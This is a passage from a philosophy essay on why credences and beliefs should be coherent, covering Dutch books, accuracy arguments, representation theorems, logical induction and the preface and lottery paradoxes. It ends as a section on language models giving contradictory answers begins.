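The argument needs a link between credences and betting prices, but real people's prices don't always match their credences. Nadia might refuse to gamble on principle, or enjoy it so much that she overpays. Defenders therefore often imagine a miser who wants only money and values each extra pound as much as the last. One could also define credences by betting prices, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy where two credences of 0.51 lead someone to pay $1.02 for a guaranteed dollar. But then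 a person who would never bet on anything has no credences, although she may be much more confident of sunshine than of snow.

Even a miser could avoid a sure loss. Suppose Nadia has bought the ticket on rain for 60p and is considering the ticket on no rain. She would have paid 60p for either ticket alone, but together they guarantee her exactly £1. Since she has already spent 60p, she might pay only 40p for the second ticket, rather than £1.20 for the pair. To rule this out, defenders of the argument have to assume that the price she will pay for a ticket shouldn't depend on which other tickets she holds. That is plausible for someone who cares only about money, but it is very close to what the argument is meant to establish, because it requires the values of bets to add up just as probabilities do.

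In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) raises the more basic objection that the Dutch book shows at most that incoherence is imprudent. If a billionaire promised Nadia a fortune for keeping her credences at 0.6 and 0.6, keeping them would be prudent, but they would still seem defective as opinions about the weather.

One answer is that the loss is a symptom of inconsistent valuation. The two tickets together are worth exactly £1, whatever happens. By pricing them at £1.20, Nadia puts two values on the same thing, even if no bookmaker ever bets with her. In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, David Christensen looks for a fault of this sort. It is irrational to believe that he will eat sausages tonight and disbelieve that he will eat sausages or pasta. He suggests that someone who is merely more confident of the first claim than of the second makes much the same mistake.

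This version explains why Nadia's opinions are at fault and not her finances. It still needs the assumption that the values of separate bets add up, since someone who prices the tickets at 60p each and the pair at £1 has not put two values on the pair. So the Dutch book should persuade anyone who already thinks that fair bets remain fair when combined, but it gives someone who doubts this little independent reason to be coherent.

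### Closer to the truth either way

Joyce wanted an argument that did not rely on bets. A plain belief is either true or false, and Joyce treats all false ones as equally inaccurate, but credences can be closer to or further from the truth. If it rains, a credence of 0.9 in rain was more accurate than 0.6, which was more accurate than 0.2. Joyce's *Norm of Gradational Accuracy* requires a rational person to aim for credences that, in her best judgement, are likely to be at least as accurate overall as any others she might adopt.

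To apply the norm, we need a way to score credences. The usual method, in which lower scores are better, gives each truth the value 1 and each falsehood the value 0, squares the difference between each credence and the corresponding value, and adds up the squares.

| Credences in rain and no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
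| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

Nadia would have been closer to the truth with 0.5 and 0.5, whatever the weather. Decision theorists say that the coherent pair *dominates* hers.

Geometry shows why. Her two credences can be plotted as a point on a square, with her credence in rain along one side and her credence in no rain along the other. The truth is one of two corners, (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the coherent pairs, which add up to 1, lie on the straight line between them. Her point, (0.6, 0.6), lies off the line, and the nearest point on the line is (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from her point to either corner equals the squared distance from (0.5, 0.5) to that corner plus the squared distance between the two points. That last squared distance is 0.02, so moving to (0.5, 0.5) reduces her squared distance from the truth by exactly 0.02 whether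 or not it rains. A similar proof works for more claims, using more dimensions.

De Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage had already used this result for a different purpose. They imagined giving a miser a dollar to state numbers for a list of claims, and then charging her a penalty based on squared error. In Joyce's example, someone states 0.6 for a claim and 0.2 for its negation. Her penalty is the average of the two squared errors, so she pays 10 cents if the claim is true and 50 cents if it is false. If she had stated 0.7 and 0.3, she would have paid 9 or 49 cents, saving a penny either way. In 1981 Roger Rosenkrantz removed the payments and treated the penalty as a measure of how far a person is from the truth, which she has reason to care about even if nobody charges her for it. Joyce takes a similar approach.

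The argument assumes that exactly one of the two claims is true. *Gradational accuracy and nonclassical semantics* (2012) removes this assumption and derives the more general rule that credences should be weighted averages of the ways the truth could turn out. A dialetheist, who thinks that a claim and its negation can both be true, might add the corner (1, 1). Credences of 0.6 and 0.6 would then be acceptable, since they result from weighting each ordinary corner 0.4 and the new one 0.2. So the accuracy argument can't show a dialetheist that she is wrong about logic, because its possibilities come from a logic she rejects.

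### Why square the errors?

The result depends on how we measure distance from the truth. If we add up the errors without squaring them, Nadia's credences of 0.6 and 0.6 score 1 whatever happens, and so do credences of 0.5 and 0.5. She therefore gains nothing by becoming coherent. With three possibilities, incoherence can even be an advantage. In a race among three evenly matched horses, a credence of ⅓ in each gives errors of ⅔, ⅓ and ⅓, which total 1⅓. A credence of 0 in each gives errors of 1, 0 and 0, which total 1. On this measure, someone who is certain that each horse will lose, though she knows that one must win, is always closer to the truth than someone with sensible credences.

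Joyce knew he couldn't simply pick a convenient measure of accuracy, and he thinks Rosenkrantz's argument from squared error begs the question. He also rejects *calibration*, which compares a person's credences with how often things happen. Suppose it rains on half the days. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 50% every day is perfectly calibrated. One who says 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one is less well calibrated, but she is closer to the truth every day.

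Joyce laid down general conditions for any reasonable measure of accuracy, and argued that on every measure that meets them, an incoherent person could have been more accurate, however things turned out, by being coherent. Maher, in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, replied that Joyce's argument for one of the conditions is invalid, his argument for another has a false premise, and the proof fails without these two. Others have since proposed different conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two sets from 2010 that single out squared error, and another that allows a wider class of *strictly proper* measures.

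On a strictly proper measure, a coherent person always expects her own credences to score better than any others. Suppose Nadia has a credence of 0.7 in rain. Under squared error, she expects a credence of *x* to score 0.7(1 − *x*)² + 0.3*x*², which simplifies to (*x* − 0.7)² + 0.21. This is lowest when *x* is 0.7, so she has no reason to change her credence. If we don't square the errors, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.4*x*, which is lowest when *x* is 1. She would then, absurdly, expect to get closer to the truth by becoming certain of rain without any new evidence.

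That is a good reason to prefer strictly proper measures, but a sceptic can ask why coherent credences should get this protection when incoherent ones don't. One answer is that any coherent credences could be the right ones. Nadia might learn that a coin has a 0.7 chance of heads and a 0.3 chance of tails, and no measure should then give her a reason to move away from credences of 0.7 and 0.3. She could never learn that it has a 0.6 chance of each. This answer is plausible, but it assumes that chances obey the laws of probability, so the argument no longer starts from accuracy alone.

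### Accuracy and evidence

Domination shows that a person should change her credences, but not what she should change them to. Take Joyce's example of credences of 0.6 and 0.2, and suppose they are her credences that a coin will land heads and that it will land tails. Suppose she also knows that the chance of heads is 0.6. The obvious way to become coherent is to raise her credence in tails to 0.4, but this would increase her penalty from 10 to 16 cents if the coin lands heads, so it doesn't dominate her current credences. Every pair of credences that does dominate them has a credence in heads above 0.6, which conflicts with what she knows.

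Meacham traces this kind of worry to Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson, who doubted that accuracy alone could account for norms about evidence. Defenders such as Joyce and Richard Pettigrew have replied that accuracy supports both sorts of norm. In the coin case, they can say that, given the chances, she should expect credences of 0.6 and 0.4 to be the most accurate. Dominance then has the smaller role of showing that she has made a mistake, and she can use her evidence to work out how to correct it.

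For plain beliefs, dominance gives a weaker result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives a true belief a positive value and a false belief a larger negative one. Someone who believes two claims that can't both be true then has a total below zero whatever happens, and would do better to believe neither. If a true belief is worth 1 and a false one −3, the best possible total for Nadia's three beliefs about the shop is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so she would do better to give up all three. If a false belief is worth only −1.5, she might score 0.5, and giving them all up no longer guarantees an improvement. So a person who minds error less can have inconsistent beliefs that no alternative is sure to beat.

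It is also unclear whether the accuracy argument belongs to the agency view. Joyce takes his accuracy norm for credences to be the counterpart of the norm that plain beliefs should be true. He notes that philosophers have grounded the truth norm in an obligation on all believers, in what it is to be a believer, or in our practice of judging beliefs, and he doesn't choose among these. His theorem supports the norm view if accuracy matters because of what credences are, but if it matters because agents want or need to be accurate, the theorem gives no reason for coherence to someone who doesn't care how near she is to the truth about the blades of grass on Papineau's lawn.

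### From preferences to credences

Savage instead inferred what people believe from what they prefer. Suppose Nadia would be equally happy with a ticket that pays £10 if the shop is open and a ticket that pays £10 if she draws one of three red cards from a pack of ten. We would naturally conclude that her credence that the shop is open is 0.3. If we could ask her about enough tickets, we could work out all her credences this way, and also her *utilities*, numbers that represent how much she wants each outcome.

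A *representation theorem* shows that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, exactly one probability function and essentially one utility function together yield those preferences, assuming she maximises expected utility. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. One of the axioms is *transitivity*, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Another is *independence*, which requires her to ignore outcomes that are the same whichever option she picks.

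The economist Maurice Allais found choices in which many people violate independence, even though it sounds innocuous. Suppose someone would rather have £1 million for certain than a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. She would also rather have a 10% chance of £5 million than an 11% chance of £1 million. Write *u* for the utility of £1 million and *v* for that of £5 million, and set the utility of getting nothing at 0. Her first preference requires *u* > 0.10*v* + 0.89*u*, so 0.11*u* > 0.10*v*. Her second requires 0.10*v* > 0.11*u*, so no utilities fit both preferences.

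Some philosophers think preferences like these are reasonable. If they are, the argument for coherence fails, because its first premise is that everyone's preferences ought to obey the axioms. The second premise is that anyone whose preferences obey the axioms has coherent credences. The conclusion is that everyone ought to have coherent credences.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that the theorem shows only that we can *represent* the person as having coherent credences, not that she has them. We can represent a cash machine as a human bank clerk, but it isn't one. In another of their examples, Sherlock Holmes has preferences that obey the axioms. A blow to the head gives him Moriarty's credences and utilities but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now thinks a certain course of action would endanger Irene Adler,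 and he wants her to be in danger, yet he still prefers to keep her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem still assigns him his old credences, which he no longer has.

Lyle Zynda showed in 2000 that the gap matters even without a blow to the head. The same preferences also fit credences that break the laws of probability, if the person combines those credences with her utilities by a different rule. Suppose a man's credence in each claim is the square of the probability the theorem assigns it. If the theorem assigns 0.5 to rain and 0.5 to no rain, his credences are both 0.25 and add up to only 0.5. But before deciding, he takes the square root of each credence. He therefore values a £1 ticket on rain at 50p, makes the same choices as a coherent person, and never accepts a Dutch book.

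Zynda concluded that these are two ways of describing one state of mind, as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two ways of describing a temperature. On this view, the man really does think rain exactly as likely as no rain, but there is no fact about whether his credence in rain is 0.5 or 0.25. He can still violate requirements on how he compares claims, such as that nothing is more likely than a tautology. But the requirement that credences add up to 1 would no longer apply to anything in his mind. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* examines when two such descriptions really differ.

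Meacham and Weisberg think Zynda's view leaves out how much more likely people find some claims than others, which affects what they do. People can decide without thinking to stake a prize on two and two making four rather than on George W. Bush being an alien. They take longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. This difference is hard to explain if the only facts about their beliefs are which claims they find more likely.

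### Credences as an interpretation

To close the gap, defenders of the argument need the principle that when a representation exists, it correctly describes what the person believes and wants. Meacham and Weisberg raise a dilemma for this principle. If it is an empirical claim, nobody has evidence for it. Real people violate the axioms, so we know little about the minds of creatures who don't. People also reveal their beliefs through fear and surprise, not only through choice. Many people know that cockroaches are harmless but would still rather leave the room than brush one off the desk.

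If the principle linking preferences to credences is true by definition, it needs no further argument. Patrick Maher suggested that attributing credences and utilities to someone is just a way of interpreting her preferences. Lewis likewise saw decision theory as a tidied-up version of the folk psychology that defines belief. On this view, having certain credences consists in being best represented as having them. So after the blow, either Holmes still has his old credences, or something else about him, such as what he says, makes another interpretation better.

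But if an interpreter considers only probability functions, any credences she attributes are guaranteed to be coherent. Suppose she finds that Nadia will pay 60p for each ticket on the weather. She can say that Nadia's credences are both 0.5 and that Nadia gets 10p worth of fun from buying a ticket. Whatever Nadia does, the interpreter will find either coherent credences or none, much as the rows of Elga and Rayo's table are coherent by assumption. The agency view then turns into the conformity view, because coherence has become part of what it is to have credences rather than something Nadia achieves.

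Meacham and Weisberg conclude that a norm requiring coherence would be empty on this reading, since everyone to whom it applied would already satisfy it. Defenders can reply that Nadia still has something to achieve, because her preferences have to obey the axioms before she can have credences in this sense, and that may take effort. This is a good reply, but the theorem then justifies nothing, because it assumes that her preferences obey the axioms and we would still need to know why they should.

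The interpreter could instead allow for incoherent credences and use evidence other than choices. If Nadia says that rain is more likely than not, says the same about no rain, and is surprised by whichever happens, credences of 0.6 in each may make better sense of her than a secret love of gambling. She could then fail to be coherent, but a theorem about preferences could no longer guarantee that the best interpretation is coherent.

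Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, starts with the coherent credences that Joyce supports and tries to derive norms for preferences from them. He observes that Joyce does not connect these credences to action, and that the representation theorems, which work in the opposite direction by starting from action, do not reach a person's actual credences. If this works, the case for coherence rests entirely on accuracy, with no support from action.

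### Must an incoherent agent lose?

One possible defence of the axioms is that anyone who violates them will lose out. Writers on AI safety have often used this idea to predict how very capable systems will behave. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes a traveller whose preferences among cities are circular, so she keeps paying for taxis and never settles. It presents this as one instance of a large family of "coherence theorems".

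Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem shows that an agent who can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a strategy that is worse than some other available one. People often write as if mathematicians had proved this, but according to Thornley, none of the theorems they cite does so. Savage's theorem, for example, shows what follows if someone obeys the axioms, but doesn't cover what happens to people who don't.

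The gap is clearest for *completeness*, the axiom that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose a woman can't compare a holiday in Norway with one in Portugal, and a £10 discount on Norway wouldn't help her decide. She has the discounted trip to Norway, swaps it for Portugal, and then swaps Portugal for Norway at full price. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she has lost £10. She can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one she has already given up, so she needn't lose anything by having incomplete preferences.

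In the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, one reader objected that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and that a looser definition would include any result linking the avoidance of some kind of self-defeating behaviour to some kind of coherence. Another thought Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of setting up a Dutch book. Neither point undermines Thornley's main claim, because an argument that violating an axiom leads to loss still needs premises about what the agent will be offered and how she chooses over time. In Nadia's case, it is a theorem that buying at her incoherent prices guarantees a loss, but the Dutch book argument has to assume that she will buy at them.

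Avoiding loss also doesn't seem to explain every kind of incoherence. Daoust (2023), in *Structural Rationality and the Property of Coherence*, counts at least 25 coherence requirements in the literature and doubts that a ban on sure losses unites them. A man who thinks he ought to apologise but doesn't intend to is a standard example of incoherence, yet he may well be better off for it.

### Coherence for reasoners who need time

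All these arguments require logical omniscience, which no real agent could achieve. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a coherent person must be as sure of this as she is that one and one make two. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts from this problem. Probability theory describes how to learn from observing a coin, but not how to handle uncertainty we could remove just by thinking longer.

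"Logical Induction" replaces the bookmaker of Dutch book arguments with a stock market. Each sentence of a formal language has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's credence in a sentence on a given day is the price at which she will buy or sell its share. As the days pass, a slow process of deduction proves one theorem after another. Traders look for mistakes in her prices, but each must use a strategy that a computer can work out in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

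A program that outputs a single number for each input can't output both 0 and 1 for input 7, so credences in those two claims should add up to at most 1, even before anyone has run the program. If a reasoner has a credence of 0.6 in each, and makes the same mistake for every later input, a trader who spots the pattern can sell her a share in each claim for a total of $1.20 per input. He will owe her at most $1, so he makes at least 20 cents each time, and his profits grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore eventually stop making this mistake, and can do so long before it learns what the program outputs. Similarly, if nobody can efficiently predict the late digits of π, it learns to give each of them about a 10% chance of being a 7.

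Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Roughly, their algorithm pools all the efficient traders into a single firm and each day finds prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. They also proved that a logical inductor's credences converge to full coherence as the number of days goes to infinity. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) stress that many other virtues follow from the logical induction criterion alone, including a well-founded trust in the reasoner's own future opinions.

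This is the most realistic version of the Dutch book, because it excuses mistakes that nobody could efficiently exploit. It also shows how little the threat of exploitation requires of a reasoner at any particular time. A reasoner fails the criterion only if a trader can make *unlimited* profits, so one who loses money for a thousand years and then improves still meets it. Changing a logical inductor's credences in any way on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and that the algorithm wastes resources and can't direct its computation to particular questions. The criterion gives a person with a finite life a direction in which to improve, but it doesn't forbid any credences she might have today, including 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain.

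## Is it always irrational to have inconsistent beliefs?

The conformity, disposition, norm and agency views try to explain why beliefs should be coherent, and most people assume that coherence includes consistency. If a reasonable person can have inconsistent beliefs, any view that rules them out is wrong. Traditionally, inconsistent beliefs are held to be always unreasonable, a claim that the book chapter *The preface paradox, fallibility and probability* calls "the conservative position". Two puzzles from the 1960s make this position hard to defend.

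### The author's confession

Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, observes that when authors thank their colleagues, they usually accept responsibility for any remaining errors and occasionally say that there are bound to be some. This admission of error is often sincere. An author whose readers have found mistakes in all her earlier books has good evidence that there are mistakes in the new one, yet she believes each statement in it. Her beliefs can't all be true, because if every statement in the book is true, her belief that it contains mistakes is false. Unlike the people who contradicted themselves about whales, she knows this as she writes.

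Suppose the book makes 100 independent claims and her evidence supports a credence of 0.99 in each. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one mistake. That chance may seem too low for outright belief, but with 459 such claims it rises to 99%. She should then be as sure of the preface as of any single claim in the book.

Makinson tentatively suggested that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the whole set is not. He admitted that this may be unwelcome, since it implies that the author would have to change her beliefs to make the set rational. It is hard to see which she should change. If she deletes one of the 100 claims at random, the chance of a mistake among the other 99 is still about 63%. She would have to delete 32 claims before a mistake became less likely than not, even though she is 99% sure of each one.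 If she gives up the confession instead, she ignores her own record. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), Makinson counted the possibility of rational inconsistent belief among the lessons of such puzzles.

### The lottery

The philosopher Henry Kyburg had published a similar puzzle in 1961. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so it seems reasonable to believe that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for all 1,000. But anyone who knows how the lottery works also believes that one ticket will win.

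In both cases, three plausible principles lead to trouble:

1. It is reasonable to believe a claim that is probable enough.
2. If it is reasonable to believe each of several claims, it is reasonable to believe their conjunction, the single claim that all of them are true.
3. It is never reasonable to believe an outright contradiction.

The first principle makes it reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose. The second makes it reasonable to believe that they will all lose. It is also reasonable to believe that one will win, so the second principle makes it reasonable to believe that they will all lose and one will win, which the third principle forbids. The author reaches a contradiction from her separate claims by the same step.

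That step is doubtful because the risks of error add up. Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, points out that a credence of 0.99 in each of two claims guarantees only a credence of at least 0.98 in their conjunction. The guaranteed minimum falls to 0.97 with three claims and to zero with 100.

Even if we reject the second principle, the author's beliefs are still inconsistent, because they can't all be true together. But no two of them contradict each other, and none is itself a contradiction. To make her consistent, we would have to show that she shouldn't have some of these beliefs.

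### Is high credence enough for belief?

One way to do this is to reject the first principle. Before the draw, many people would hesitate to say flatly that a ticket will lose, but they would say that it lost after reading the result in a newspaper, even one that misprints more than one result in 1,000. Perhaps belief requires the right kind of evidence, and long odds aren't enough.

Raising the credence required for belief would not solve the lottery paradox, because a large enough lottery recreates it for any threshold below 1. If belief requires a credence above 0.999, for example, a lottery with more than 1,000 tickets is enough. A threshold of exactly 1 would leave people with hardly any beliefs.

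The point about newspapers is also less helpful with the preface paradox, because a historian's claims rest on archives and witnesses, not on odds. If she doesn't believe them, it is hard to say that anyone believes anything. Lai mentions several philosophers, including Dana Nelkin and Keith DeRose, who deny that such an author is fully justified in her individual claims. In *Round Table on Coherence (Part I)*, Fitelson objects that attempts to save consistency tend to imply implausible things about what evidence supports.

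The dissertation *Rational Belief in the Impossible* (1991) defends the compromise that a person can rationally believe an inconsistent set of claims unless she knows it is inconsistent. This would excuse Watson, who can't see at a glance that Moriarty's sentence is a contradiction, but not the author or the lottery player. Anyone who defends the compromise must therefore still find fault with one of their beliefs.

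A more radical response is to talk only about credence, not belief. The author's credences obey the laws of probability, so on this view there would be nothing wrong with her. Colleagues suggest this to Easwaran's heroine, Dr. Truthlove, but she wants to know what credences are, whether a human mind could have infinitely precise ones, and why they should act like beliefs above any particular threshold. Easwaran thinks Dr. Truthlove can avoid these questions by starting with beliefs and her wish for them to be true.

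### A weaker requirement

According to Fitelson, David Christensen and Niko Kolodny conclude that there are no coherence requirements on plain belief as such. Fitelson and Easwaran also reject consistency as a requirement, but they replace it with a weaker one modelled on the accuracy argument for credences.

Fitelson considers a person who either believes or disbelieves each claim on a list, and measures her distance from the truth by counting her mistakes. Consistency requires that she make no mistakes in at least one possible situation. Fitelson and Easwaran require only that no other set of opinions on the same claims would contain fewer mistakes than hers in some situations and no more than hers in any.

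A lottery with three tickets shows the difference. Someone who believes that each ticket will lose and that one will win makes exactly one mistake, whichever wins. If she switches to believing that ticket 1 will win and keeps her other beliefs, she makes no mistakes if it wins and two if it loses. Her new opinions are consistent, but neither set is sure to do at least as well as the other. Her original opinions meet the weaker requirement even though they are inconsistent.

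Fitelson also wants the requirement to follow from a modest assumption about evidence. The assumption is that if a person's opinions are reasonable, some assignment of probabilities makes everything she believes more likely than not and everything she disbelieves less likely than not. The requirement does follow, because reversing any of these opinions would replace a judgement that is probably right with one that is probably wrong, and so raise her expected number of mistakes. A rival set that never made more mistakes than hers could not have a higher expected number, so no rival set beats hers in the way the requirement forbids.

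How much inconsistency this allows depends on the number of claims. If *n* claims can't all be true, at least one is false in every possible situation, so their chances of being false add up to at least 1. At least one claim therefore has a chance of 1/*n* or more of being false. If the claims are consistent once any one of them is removed, the highest credence they can all share is 1 − 1/*n*.

| Number of claims | Highest credence all can share |
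|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.9 |
| 1,001 | 0.999 |

So no evidence can make both a claim and its negation more likely than not. But Fitelson's requirement allows Nadia's three beliefs about the corner shop, since each could have a probability of two thirds.

A stricter standard for belief would rule them out. In Easwaran's model, a person gains an amount R for each true belief and loses an amount W for each false one. If her credence in a claim is *x*, the expected value of believing it is *x*R − (1 − *x*)W, which is positive only when *x* is greater than W/(R + W). If W is three times R, belief requires a credence above 0.75, and Nadia can't have that in all three claims. If W is nine times R, the threshold is 0.9, which rules out every inconsistent set of ten or fewer claims but not every set of eleven. However much a person minds being wrong, she could expect to gain by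 believing some large enough inconsistent set. The model also suggests an answer to Dr. Truthlove's question about the threshold, since the threshold depends on how she weighs truth against error.

Giving up the rule about conjunctions is a problem because people use it whenever they argue from several premises at once. The problem is small in short arguments, since ten premises with a credence of 0.99 each guarantee at least 0.9 for their conjunction. In the 2012 paper, Makinson proposed partly rehabilitating the rule as a "lossy" one, which a reasoner can safely use a few times as long as she remembers that she may lose some probability each time.

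### Dividing the author's mind

Lai tries to keep both the author's beliefs and the principle of consistency by appealing to fragmentation, the division of a mind into separate bodies of belief. Suppose Anna, a historian, has written such a preface. If her mind is divided, the principle doesn't apply to her, because it covers only people with one unified body of belief that guides everything they do. If her mind is unified, she can call up all her claims and the evidence for them at once, and then she has no good reason to confess to a mistake. Lai concludes that Anna does not have rational beliefs that are inconsistent in either case.

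Neither half of the dilemma is convincing. If a principle doesn't apply to Anna, she hasn't broken it, but her beliefs still can't all be true. And if she has perfect access to her evidence, that evidence may still support each of the 100 claims only to degree 0.99. She could then work out the 63% chance of a mistake more easily than the rest of us. Lai replies that worrying about evidence she hasn't seen leads to scepticism, since by that standard nobody could rationally believe that there is still furniture in the room they have just left. But Anna's worry is based on her record of mistakes in earlier books, not on the possibility of thieves or evil demons.

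Lai also points out that it would be absurd to add such a preface to a book of only two sentences if the author vividly remembered both sentences and the reasons for them. That is true, but probability already explains it, since two claims with a credence of 0.99 each leave at most a 2% chance of a mistake. Anna's case also differs from Lewis's confusion about Princeton. Lewis changed his mind as soon as he put his beliefs about the street and the railway together, whereas Anna can think about the whole book, see that her beliefs can't all be true, and reasonably leave the preface as it is.

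### Closure and clutter

Closure faces the preface problem as well as Harman's objection that people should not clutter their minds with trivial consequences. This principle of *clutter avoidance* excuses someone who believes that the shop is shut from inferring that either the shop is shut or pigs can fly. But it doesn't permit her to deny this consequence, which would make her beliefs inconsistent.

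One weaker rule would require a person to accept a consequence of her beliefs only if she is considering whether it is true. Another would forbid her to disbelieve what follows from her beliefs. Both avoid clutter, but the preface paradox is a counterexample to both when there are enough premises. The author is considering whether everything in her book is true, and she disbelieves that it is. The rules are safer when the consequence follows from a single belief, since a claim is never more probable than what it entails. With a few premises, they are safe if the person is confident enough of each.

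Even *modus ponens*, the inference from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q", can lead to the preface paradox. Way reports that Worsnip rejects closure under this rule for reasons related to the paradox. One way to derive the paradox starts with the logical truth that if A, then if B, then both A and B. If the author believes this, along with A and B, she can use the rule once to reach "if B, then both A and B" and again to reach "both A and B". By repeating these steps, she would come to believe that all 100 of her claims are true. So if she has to accept everything that modus ponens yields from her beliefs and simple logical truths, she has to accept the conjunction of her claims too.

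### Avoiding inconsistency and following reasons

Even when beliefs plainly contradict each other, it is difficult to show that people ought to be consistent. Daoust distinguishes the claim that one ought to be consistent from the claim that one ought not to be inconsistent, and takes the first to mean that *every* consistent combination of beliefs has something in its favour, even one made up entirely of falsehoods. An accuracy argument can't show that. Suppose a true belief is worth 1 and a false one −1.5. Someone who believes both that the shop is open and that it isn't scores −0.5 whether or not it is open, and would do better to have no opinion. But if she kept only the false belief, she would be consistent and score −1.5. In Daoust's comparison, a person's conclusive reason not to drink gin gives her no reason to drink petrol.

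On this account, Kolodny can be right that there is no reason to be consistent as such, even if there is a reason not to contradict oneself. Daoust rejects the reply that all the consistent combinations form a single option, the only alternative to inconsistency, because this hides important differences between them. Some of those combinations are terrible. The reason against inconsistency also depends on caring more about avoiding error than about believing truths. Otherwise a person could do well by believing both that a coin will land heads and that it will land tails, since one of those beliefs is bound to be true.

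Heinzelmann (2024), in *Rationality is not coherence*, uses conflicts between coherence requirements to argue more generally that we should understand rationality as responding to reasons, not as coherence. One example is Agamemnon, who believes that he ought to sacrifice his daughter to appease a goddess and also that he ought to spare her. Heinzelmann points out that these beliefs do not contradict each other, because the negation of "I ought to do it" is "it is not the case that I ought to", which is weaker than "I ought not to do it". But in John Broome's theory, rationality requires people to intend whatever they believe they ought to do and can do. Agamemnon must therefore intend both to sacrifice his daughter and not to, which another of Broome's requirements forbids. So on this theory he can't be rational while he holds both beliefs, even if he has good evidence for each. But Heinzelmann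 thinks he may be responding perfectly well to a dreadful situation.

Agamemnon resembles the author, since both have good reasons for each of their attitudes, yet those attitudes together violate a coherence requirement. But Heinzelmann's examples concern intentions, so they don't directly show that inconsistent beliefs can be rational. Broome has accepted, in correspondence with Heinzelmann, that Agamemnon can't be rational, and thinks this casts no doubt on the coherence view. Broome's requirement on belief, as Heinzelmann quotes it, forbids only believing both a claim and its negation. The author meets this requirement as long as she doesn't combine her 100 claims into one.

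### What each view can keep

The conformity view is most plausible for contradictory pairs of beliefs. An interpreter can't tell what Nadia will do if she believes both that the shop is open and that it is shut. The author, who believes every claim in her book but also believes that the book contains a mistake, is much easier to interpret. She will defend any claim in the book if a critic attacks it, and she may also set up a web page for corrections. Since she can do both, an interpreter has no reason to deny that she has all the beliefs she professes. Her beliefs are harder to represent in the possible-worlds model. If every claim in the book is true in all the worlds she hasn't ruled out, the book contains no mistake in any of those worlds. A defender of the model must treat the author's mind as divided or represent her by credences instead.

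The disposition view has a similar difficulty. Worsnip's test is whether people are disposed to give up one of their attitudes when they know and consciously attend to all of them. The book's author knows what she believes and feels no pressure to give up anything. One could object that nobody can attend to 100 beliefs at once, but then the test has no clear result for large sets. If someone said of each ticket in a ten-ticket lottery that it would lose, and then said that one would win, she would sound as if she were joking. This may be because we expect belief to involve more than good odds, or because a 10% risk is too high. Either way, the pressure to revise her beliefs does not carry over to the beliefs in the book. Worsnip leaves open whether logical consistency is a genuine requirement, and the preface case is a good reason to think that it isn't for large sets.

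Defenders of the norm view can say that the author has broken a rule. If false beliefs are incorrect, at least one of her beliefs must be incorrect. But she can't tell which, and she could be sure of obeying the rule only by believing very little. Defenders may therefore call her blameless, as we might excuse a doctor whose best treatment fails. On this view, complete success includes consistency across a large set of beliefs, but a reasonable person may have inconsistent ones.

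The agency view gives the simplest explanation of why the size of an inconsistent set of beliefs matters. Someone who believes all 100 claims can expect 99 truths and one mistake on average, which is worthwhile unless she minds error at least 99 times as much as she values truth. Someone who believes a contradictory pair always gets one truth and one mistake. But on this explanation, how much inconsistency is acceptable depends on how much a person minds error relative to how much she values truth. If Nadia minds error only one and a half times as much as she values truth, and has a credence of 0.65 in each of her three beliefs about the shop, she can expect to gain by keeping them all.

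## How often do language models contradict themselves, and can one belief lie behind conflicting answers?

The writer in the preface paradox can explain why she accepts claims that can't all be true. Language models also give answers that can't all be true, usually without such an explanation, and researchers have begun to measure how often.

A *language model* is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text will continue. It assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If someone asks whether the corner shop is open at six, and the model gives "No" a probability of 0.8 and "Yes" 0.2, it will answer "Yes" in about two conversations out of ten. The probabilities depend on everything in the *context window*, the text the model is continuing,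 so a change in the question's wording, an earlier remark or a page of the model's own reasoning can alter them. An *instance* is a language model together with one particular text in its context window, so two separate conversations with the same model involve two instances.

### Right once, wrong the next time

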